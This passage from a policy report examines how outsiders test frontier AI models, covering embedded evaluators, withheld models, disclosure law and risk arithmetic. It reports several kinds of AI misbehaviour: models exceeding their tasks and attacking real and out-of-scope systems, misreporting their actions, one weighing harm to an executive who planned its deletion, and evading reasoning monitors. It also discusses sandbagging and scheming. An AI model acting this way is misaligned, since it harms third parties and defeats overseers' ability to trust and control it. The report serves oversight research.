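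(1 − 0.79 × r)^51 = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.07

METR could therefore have found nothing even if the model had sandbagged in about 7% of runs like these. It acknowledged that its evidence was weak and drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample.

In another test, METR gave the model control over the emergency call for a trapped executive who was about to delete the model. It never cancelled the call in ten runs, but in one trace it considered whether letting him come to harm would serve its instructions. An outsider would have seen only the ten good outcomes. The trace gives testers a reason to vary the scenario and see whether the decision changes, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since a careful person might also weigh a bad option and reject it.

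Reasoning traces are informative only if the developer hasn't trained the model to keep suspicious reasoning out of them. OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning. METR relied on this and several other assurances, which it said it hadn't verified. A tester who could inspect the training records could check the claim directly.

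Access to a model without its classifiers can change how it compares with another model. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off. Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were fully simulated. In OpenAI's own test with tempting targets, Astra had appeared better behaved than Sol. The simulations differed, so both results may be right, but someone who had read only OpenAI's result would have been too confident that Astra stays within its task.

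### Evaluators inside the companies

All these tests examine a model that the company hands over shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

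In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". The two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR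 can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Only METR has these terms. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier get less access but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI announced four pilots on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with METR's work at Anthropic.

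| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's | Redactions in narrow categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful attempts) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts, monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
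| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and training data | Limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | The company's own analysis platform, used inside OpenAI | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

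Goodfire's work resembles white-box testing of a closed model, which Charnock and colleagues found no examples of in January. But its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looks a lot like contract work.

The evaluators don't claim to have what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own.

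Assessors' access to people is also disputed. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If someone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

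The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. The pilots could still be valuable, because no public test could reproduce the records METR will see of OpenAI's largest training run. It is too soon to judge the results, since Transluce was due to start only in early December 2026 and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### What no number of queries reveals

Some facts about a model, such as how often attackers get past its safeguards in real traffic, are only in the company's records, so testers can't learn them even with unlimited API access.

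| Information | What the public gets | Outsiders who get more |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | General descriptions | Apollo Research and METR, for selected OpenAI data |
| Internal test results | Summaries in system cards | Transluce at OpenAI, METR at Anthropic |
| Safeguard design and failure rates | The company's own account | The British and American government testers, METR |
| Security against theft | The company's own account | Possibly METR at Anthropic |
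| Internal use | Occasional statements | METR at Anthropic, Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Incident logs | What companies or victims disclose | METR, for particular incidents and one OpenAI training run |

Public information about training data can be limited. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI names its web crawler and explains how website owners can opt out. A biologist can't tell from this whether the model was trained on a particular set of virology papers.

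Outsiders can check their own test results against internal ones. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, the draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

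Government testers have received unusual detail about safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their classifiers and information about known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) points out that these arrangements are voluntary for the company. The British institute's experts found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. The safeguards' average refusal rate would have been a poor guide to what such experts could do.

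Security against theft is the largest gap. OpenAI's pilots concentrate on alignment and safeguards, and their announced tasks don't include checking how well the company protects its model weights.

The broadest outside look so far at companies' internal use of AI models is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except in cases the report notes. Such a statement is easy for a company to allow and makes a redacted report much more credible.

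Incident logs are hard to analyse even for testers who are allowed to see them. Two METR researchers and one from another safety organisation had six days at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, after OpenAI first offered two days. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Giving testers more documents without more time may not improve their reports much.

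### Who can stop a report

Outside testers usually sign confidentiality agreements. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, as is anything a tester discovers by using it. The tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was subject to OpenAI's approval. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for sensitive information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the report as "robust formal oversight".

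This warning applies more widely. If a company can block reports, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical or just the ones it was willing to approve, even if it has never blocked any.

The new agreements deal with this partly by letting evaluators describe the limits on their work. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused.

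These rights don't help much with models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will test at least one of them but can't publish the results. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the findings could still influence OpenAI.

How much evaluators learn from interviews also depends on employees' willingness to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

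Payment can also compromise a tester's independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the result, but a tester who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to be harsh. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only computing and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie. METR's findings will be easier to trust than Accenture's, even if Accenture does the work well.

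### The case for limits

Developers have real reasons to restrict access, and Charnock and colleagues list several. A tester could misuse a helpful-only model, and leaked details of a classifier could help attackers get around it. Someone with access to log-probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

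Outside tests can also cause harm by accident. OpenAI described a security exercise in which a misconfigured outside test environment gave its models access to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Developers have made similar mistakes in their own tests, so the incident is more a reason to set up all test environments carefully than to exclude outside testers.

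The company also needs staff to supervise each outside team and answer its questions, and a 20-day test can delay a release. The company may change the model during the test, so that the evaluators end up testing a version it never sells. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and protecting training data and weights. It considers open-ended tests most valuable on models that are about to be released or already have been, because earlier versions may show faults that training later removes.

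Evaluators have fairly good answers to the security objections. Testers can use many grey-box and some white-box methods through an API, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. Other industries let inspectors read sensitive documents in supervised rooms, give them accounts that expire, and log everything they open. Charnock and colleagues argue that AI companies could do the same. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that a developer can grant much more access than OpenAI has and still consider the risk acceptable.

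The dispute about early versions is harder to settle because the two sides are asking different questions. Buyers want to know about the finished product, so a fault that training removed matters little to them. But a model can also do harm before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the attack did real damage whether or not a later version would have behaved better. To assess harm of that kind, evaluators have to see the model while the company is still training and using it.

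The findings from better access also have to affect what companies do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The announced terms of OpenAI's pilots give evaluators no power to delay a training run or a release. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about its access, it can take the dispute to the company's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI still decides what happens to the model.

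## Withheld models and the rules on disclosure

A developer also decides whether to release a model. If it doesn't, outsiders can't test the model. They know only what the developer discloses, voluntarily or because a law requires it, and what the model does to other people's systems.

### Five models the public had to do without

Some models stay private for two weeks and others for good.

| Model | Key date | Who could use it then | Latest reported position |
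|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad mathematics model | August 2025, when GPT-5 launched without it | OpenAI | Release still months away at that point |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026, start of internal use | Anthropic, later also selected partners | Not public in late June, though Anthropic has sold later Mythos-class models with added safeguards since June 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, 2026, release cancelled | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead on November 17 |
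| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026, announced | Selected cyber defenders | On sale since November 10 to Google's top-tier subscribers and paying API customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5, 2026, announced | Selected security customers | OpenAI plans to offer it to all approved customers in the same tier |

*The Hidden AI Frontier*, a report by Acharya and Delaney for the think tank IAPS, opens with the example of the mathematics model. That model had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but people who judged OpenAI by GPT-5 were judging a different model.

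Carbon, the briefest case, topped the Artificial Analysis index while almost nobody could try it, and already had a stronger rival when it went on sale. Google announced it with a score of 59, the highest at the time, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) dates the wider release to November 10. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 earlier the same day. A week later, the index scored Fable 5.2 at 65 and Carbon at 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

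During those 13 days, only Google's chosen partners could check its claims about Carbon. After the release, subscribers could check some of them too. However, Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reported that the published cybersecurity scores came from tests without the model's usual safeguards, so subscribers may be unable to reproduce them, as with Astra.

A restricted model can still leave evidence that outsiders can examine. The Indian Express article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. This is better evidence than a score on OpenAI's own benchmark because OpenAI doesn't control Mozilla's classification. But the count doesn't show how much the researchers helped, how many flaws the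 model missed or how many of its reports were false alarms.

The claims about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, are harder to interpret. The Indian Express reported that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch account that OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential issues at a total cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. A potential flaw is much less alarming than one with a working exploit, and a reader without access to the model can't tell which description is right.

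Outsiders know even less about GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported its own actions, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model also relied on external tools when this was unsafe, but was less likely to slack off on difficult work. OpenAI therefore faced a trade-off, because training a model to persist can also make it less willing to stop and ask. Neither account gives a failure rate, so readers cannot tell whether the model overstepped once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand.

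The missing figures also make the next model harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after news of the cancellation. In the parts of the new system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI compares it with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising tests and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, or it may only have returned to roughly where it was in September. The cancellation is at least good evidence that a company will sometimes cancel a launch because of its own safety tests.

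Even a released model can be quite different inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use helpful-only versions for research. Employees may be able to change a model's standing instructions, and the model may have permission to edit experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. A customer using the same weights through an API can't reproduce any of these conditions.

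OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first *externally released* model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, one level below Critical. This description leaves open whether an internal model met that threshold earlier.

### What 105 days are worth

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 essay on AI Futures Notes, the blog of the forecasting group AI Futures. The public first got a Mythos-class model 105 days later, on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

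METR's time horizon offers one way to tell whether 105 days is a long time. Suppose horizons double every four months, or about 122 days, which is between METR's long-run rate of seven months and the 89 days it measured for the period since 2024. The frontier would then have moved by a factor of:

2^(105/122) ≈ 1.8

If the best internal model had a horizon of 10 hours in February, its successor in June would have a horizon of about 18 hours. The next table shows the same calculation for other rates and for Carbon's much shorter wait.

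| Doubling time | Growth in 13 days (Carbon) | Growth in 105 days (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.11 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.08 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 1.04 times | 1.4 times |

The public therefore loses very little from a two-week pause to let defenders prepare. A delay of several months matters much more, and more still if progress speeds up, because the same delay covers twice as many doublings when the doubling time halves.

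The factor of 1.8 assumes that capabilities inside Anthropic grow steadily, without sudden jumps. METR can't confirm this because Mythos Preview was already at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The calculation also uses the length of software tasks a model can complete as a proxy for its general ability.

A third assumption is that Fable 5 gave the public what Anthropic's staff had in February. Fable 5 was a later model and probably a stronger one, so on ordinary work the public may have been less than 1.8 times behind on June 9. In biology and hacking the public was probably further behind, because the classifiers passed so many of those requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff may also have had something newer than Fable 5 by then. The factor is a rough measure of how far the frontier moved while the public had no Mythos-class model, not of the gap on any particular day.

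### Why some researchers worry before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a company can put the public at risk by merely possessing a powerful AI model or using it in private. This would make powerful AI different from most products, which mainly endanger the people who use them, so that it makes sense to test them before they go on sale.

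METR describes three ways an unreleased model could cause harm. Thieves could steal the weights, which a test just before release would not prevent. Employees could misuse the model. Or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A company can stop using the model internally at any time, but the weights could be stolen for as long as the company keeps them.

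In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research develop the third possibility. They worry most that a company could unknowingly give its AI research to a model that schemes, meaning one that covertly pursues its own goals. As its job grew, such a model would gain access to more computing power and more of the company's systems, and it could influence later models. In their other scenario, which doesn't require a scheming model, AI speeds up a company's research enough that a few people could gain enormous power before voters or governments notice.

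Acharya and Delaney are more concerned about national security. They argue that hidden models will be the first to develop skills useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that adversaries badly want to steal these models. A security failure could also carry over from one generation of models to the next if the stolen or compromised model helps build its successor.

The argument about unintended goals has the best evidence, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test with no malicious user involved. By September 2026, OpenAI had adopted several of the measures METR had recommended. It required Astra to pass an alignment test before internal use, isolated the model's development more strictly, encrypted saved versions of the model, and monitored all of its reasoning and actions.

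The larger scenarios remain speculative. Nobody has publicly documented a model scheming throughout a company's research programme, although outsiders would have had little chance of noticing if one had. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that very little public information exists about how companies use their models internally. That makes their scenarios hard to confirm or dismiss, which is a fairly good reason to ask companies for more information.

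None of these researchers wants companies to publish everything. METR concedes that secrecy gives a model some protection. Acharya and Delaney want officials and auditors to see more of the withheld models, while rivals, hackers and hostile governments see no more than they do now.

### The case against holding models back

The AI Futures essay argues that delaying the release of a dangerous model may do more harm than good unless the company also slows its internal work.

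According to this argument, a rule that only delays release acts too late. Companies use their current model to help develop the next one. If the current model has bad goals and does most of the research, it may pass those goals on. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be able to fake good behaviour or escape, and the company and its government will probably be under heavy pressure to use it.

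Meanwhile, the delay leaves everyone else with older models and a poorer idea of what is coming. Customers can't use the new model to build defences or do safety research, and the company's staff have an advantage over everyone else. The author thinks that giving access only to a few selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release. For models that could nearly automate AI research, the author even suggests reversing the usual order and releasing a model publicly before the company uses it for that research.

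The essay often refers to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company's secret models are far more advanced than its public ones. The scenario makes the argument easier to follow but isn't evidence for it. The more practical claim, that legislators and the public learn from models they can use, is easier to support, because almost all independent benchmark results, reviews and user studies about frontier AI come from released models.

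The obvious objection to releasing models publicly is that people could use them to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The author accepts this for the short term, and thinks delay probably reduces the danger from the first models that could cause a catastrophe. But society has to face such models eventually. If companies release improvements gradually, defenders can adapt to each one, but nobody will have had time to prepare if companies hold models back and then release a much stronger one. The author thinks the effect of delay is unclear over one to five years and probably harmful after that, but admits to being unsure about all of this.

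The reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model as attackers, so even a short head start is clearly useful. Mozilla, for example, could begin to fix the Firefox flaws before criminals had GPT-6 Cyber. Withholding also works only for a limited time, because open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking. A developer that held a model back for a year on these grounds would spend much of that year withholding skills that attackers could find elsewhere.

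In biology, by contrast, the author concedes that attackers probably have more of an advantage, but thinks refusals can block dangerous requests without hurting defenders much. That would favour releasing a model with strict filters, roughly as Anthropic did with Fable 5, over withholding it altogether. Those filters considerably hindered legitimate researchers, as the blocked questions on high-school biology suggest.

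Partial access doesn't satisfy the defenders either. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were getting frequent refusals from frontier models. OpenAI responded by dividing Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red is for authorised testing with specialised models. OpenAI says Blue has safeguards tailored to defensive work, whereas Axios said it gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level cyber guardrails. By November, according to The Vanguard USA, some researchers were complaining that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who had removed the guardrails from open models.

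Another objection is that release helps competitors. Other companies can use a public model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which speeds up the whole field. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing models, and suggests that safeguards on AI research requests could reduce it. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might still support delayed release as a first step, hoping that limits on internal use will follow. The author asks people with that plan to be open about it.

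In 2026, the American government placed export controls on Fable 5, which took the model offline soon after launch, and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. Both models later became available. The author thinks the controls may have delayed Anthropic's own use of Fable 5 but didn't delay its development of new models. If that is right, the restrictions mostly had the effect the essay warns about. Outside testers lost access to Fable 5 for several weeks, while Anthropic could keep building its successor.

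### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper compared the American and European rules as they stood in January 2026. Most of the table comes from their comparison.

| Law | What the company publishes | What goes to officials | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A report on risks, tests and outside evaluators before a public release | Quarterly summaries about internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | Yes, but it doesn't define how extensive the use must be |
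| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same report | Registration, quarterly summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, with the same undefined threshold and only within New York |
| The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice | A summary of the training data | A detailed report on each model placed on the market, a more general safety framework, and reports of serious incidents | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |

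AI Futures Notes says that SB 53's requirement to publish a report applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth as many operations.

These laws give officials much more information than they give the public. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for six months and then abandons it. Under SB 53, California's officials might read about it in two confidential summaries. The public might never learn that it existed, because the company must publish a report only when it prepares to release a model. The public might never have learned about GPT-6.1 Astra either if OpenAI hadn't already been planning a launch, which meant it had to explain why it was withholding the model.

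Even officials receive only descriptions of risks in the American summaries, without the test data behind them, and neither state can verify the summaries independently. Each company also decides which internal changes to report between quarterly summaries. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in a quarter, so a summary can be badly out of date before the next one arrives.

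New York requires developers to register, so its officials will at least know which companies to ask. California has no such list, but unlike New York, it protects certain employees who report dangers. That protection could matter for models that outsiders can't see, because employees may be the only people able to contradict a company's account.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than the other state's. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it internally, which is longer than either state allows. This is only a rough comparison, because the state deadlines cover reports to the states' own officials and apply only to incidents that meet the legal definitions.

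European law may cover more of what companies do internally, but courts and regulators haven't settled how much. Kwon and Casper note that the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A model that helps design its successor might qualify for this exemption, or it might count as a tool in everyday commercial use, and companies have an incentive to argue that it qualifies. Companies also don't have to submit the most detailed reports until they put a model on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mostly have to rely on the company's general safety framework.

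Stix and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025 after reading more than 20 laws and proposals. They found that "deploy" could include internal use in most of them, and that some explicitly covered it. The two papers are compatible because a law can cover internal models even if officials have no practical way of finding out which models exist. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because officials need information to begin overseeing a company but can only get it through oversight.

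The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has this problem in an extreme form. It would let regulators demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and its penalties would apply only once a company released a model.

The US government has so far relied on agreements with the companies instead. Six of them signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Google also takes part in the government's voluntary testing of models before release, according to Mediafax. Neither arrangement gives the public a legal right to see anything.

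Laws that apply mainly at release may also make private use more attractive, if a company must publish a report before selling a model but needs only a short confidential summary to use it privately. AI Futures Notes objects to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Act partly for this reason. Kwon and Casper identify the same imbalance, though they want better oversight and do not object to laws of this kind. A legislator could address both concerns by strengthening the duties on internal use without adding to those at release.

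### What companies disclose without being forced to

Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Outsiders could at least test both models themselves, because customers had access to them. They cannot test an internal model, so they have no information about it if the developer doesn't publish a report.

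The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions and scored several companies for the first time, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a drop of 18 points makes it unlikely that developers were becoming more open. The 2025 scores came too early to reflect SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

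Some disclosures in 2026 were much better than that average. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of IAPS, had argued in the Transformer article that companies should announce dangerous capabilities when they notice them, to give the public time to prepare. OpenAI did almost exactly this in August 2026 when it warned about Astra's cyber capabilities. It issued the warning the day after reaching its conclusion and about four weeks before the launch, which gave defenders extra time.

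An announcement like this invites unwelcome questions from regulators and customers, but it can also be good publicity, because the market learns that a very capable product is on the way. A company has much less to gain from announcing that an internal model has deceived its staff, so a legal duty to disclose would be most useful for findings of that kind.

### Proposals for reporting on internal models

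Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before they start using a powerful model internally, as they already do before a release. The card would describe what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safety measures are in place, and it would go to selected employees and government agencies. Before internal use, the company would also test the model for scheming and decide which employees may use it and for what.

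They recommend enforcing this through an internal team that handles the practical work and an internal board that oversees the team's decisions. Companies and governments would prepare emergency plans together in case these defences failed. Many of the ideas come from industries that handle dangerous materials before any product goes on sale, such as those working with pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. Kwon and Casper make a similar comparison with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data.

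The main weakness of these proposals is that they rely heavily on the company's own staff. An internal board may hesitate to stop a model that its colleagues depend on, particularly if a competitor is ahead. METR's proposals would make such failures more visible. METR wants companies to publish their rules for deciding whether to build larger models, to disclose dangerous capabilities, and to give much stronger protection to employees who report that a company has broken its own rules.

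A useful report would also cover how the company uses the model, because a model with permission to start training runs is more dangerous than the same model used as a writing assistant. Much of this information, such as the model's exact permissions and the known gaps in its monitoring, could help a rival or a thief, so it belongs in a confidential version for officials. The public version could state how capable the model is, roughly what share of the company's research it does, and whether an outside tester has examined it.

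If companies published the date each model entered internal use and its scores on a few standard benchmarks at that time, outsiders could measure the gap between internal and public models directly, rather than estimate it from a trend in time horizons, and see whether it was growing. Dates would be among the easiest things to publish, and neither they nor the scores would reveal much about how a model works.

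## Judging risk from public evidence

A capability causes harm only when a person or an AI agent uses it. To judge risk from a test result, an official has to trace the several steps that connect the result to a particular kind of harm. There is strong public evidence about some of these steps and almost none about others.

### From a capability to a harm

Judging risk starts with a threat, such as a criminal gang that wants to break into hospital networks. The attack requires certain capabilities, such as writing code to exploit a newly discovered flaw. The gang must be able to get that help from a model, or an agent with the right permissions must be able to act by itself, and safeguards must fail to stop either. The attack must also cause harm that wouldn't have happened anyway, which depends on the hospitals' defences and on what the gang could already do.

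The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the early steps, in which companies develop threat scenarios with experts and look for the bottleneck that currently prevents the harm. If novices would fail at a biological attack because they lack laboratory skills, the useful test is whether a model can supply those skills. A high score on a virology exam doesn't show that it can, as the biology trial suggested.

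Companies don't always write these steps down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for its use and publication of risk models. The framework mentioned uplift to people seeking weapons but didn't explain how that uplift would lead to harm.

For misuse, simple arithmetic shows how the steps combine:

extra successful attacks = N × u × (1 − s) × (q₁ − q₀)

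N is the number of people who attempt the attack, u is the share who turn to the model, and s is the share of those whom the safeguards stop. The chances of success with and without the model's help are q₁ and q₀. Suppose there are 10,000 attackers, half use the model, the safeguards stop 90% of them, and the model's help raises the chance of success from 2% to 5%. (These numbers are invented.) The model then adds:

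10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 15 attacks

Public tests can help estimate s and q₁, but not N or u. If the estimates of N and of the share who get past the safeguards could each be off by a factor of ten, the answer could be off by a factor of 100, however precisely a benchmark has measured the model.

Uplift, the difference between q₁ and q₀, is slow to measure because measuring it requires a trial with people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using data from past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the prediction crosses a set threshold. This would make public benchmarks much more useful for judging risk, but the predictions can't be better than the trials they are based on. The biology trial's results were consistent with either a large benefit or a large hindrance.

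### Why a success proves more than a failure

A single success in a fair test shows that a model can write a particular working exploit, but not that it can do so reliably. The tester still has to read the transcript and rule out a leaked answer or a flaw in the scoring.

A model can fail a test for several reasons. It may lack the ability, or it may have underperformed deliberately. The harness may have been poor, the budget may have been too small, or a safeguard may have blocked the request.

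Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that better prompting can't rule out the possibility that a model is hiding an ability. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to check two proofs, one of which contains a subtle error. A model that sees the error can pretend not to, but a model that can't see it has to treat the two proofs alike, and an evaluator who knows about the error will notice. So a model can hide an ability but can't fake one, and an evaluator who sees only the answers can't distinguish a perfect imitation of a weaker model from a model that is actually weaker.

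The proof is about idealised agents and assumes that the stronger model knows what the evaluator can detect. A real model would have to reproduce a weaker model's mistakes consistently over thousands of questions, and any slips would leave traces. But Mahran cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to approximate a weaker model's results, so such imitation isn't purely theoretical.

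*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies a similar objection to a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued from test results that a model lacked the situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth it would need to scheme. The reviewers replied that this argument assumes its conclusion, because a model with even modest strategic awareness could deliberately fail a test of that awareness. They also found that nine of the 11 awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish a task. For both reasons, the model's failure on all 11 tests is much weaker evidence of inability than it first appears.

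### When a failure is informative

How much a failure proves depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a model without it never passes. If the test would reveal the ability 90% of the time, the chance that the model has it after a failure is:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

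If the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends estimating that detection rate by running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Kaur says companies often build such models but almost never report how often the test detects the ability in them.

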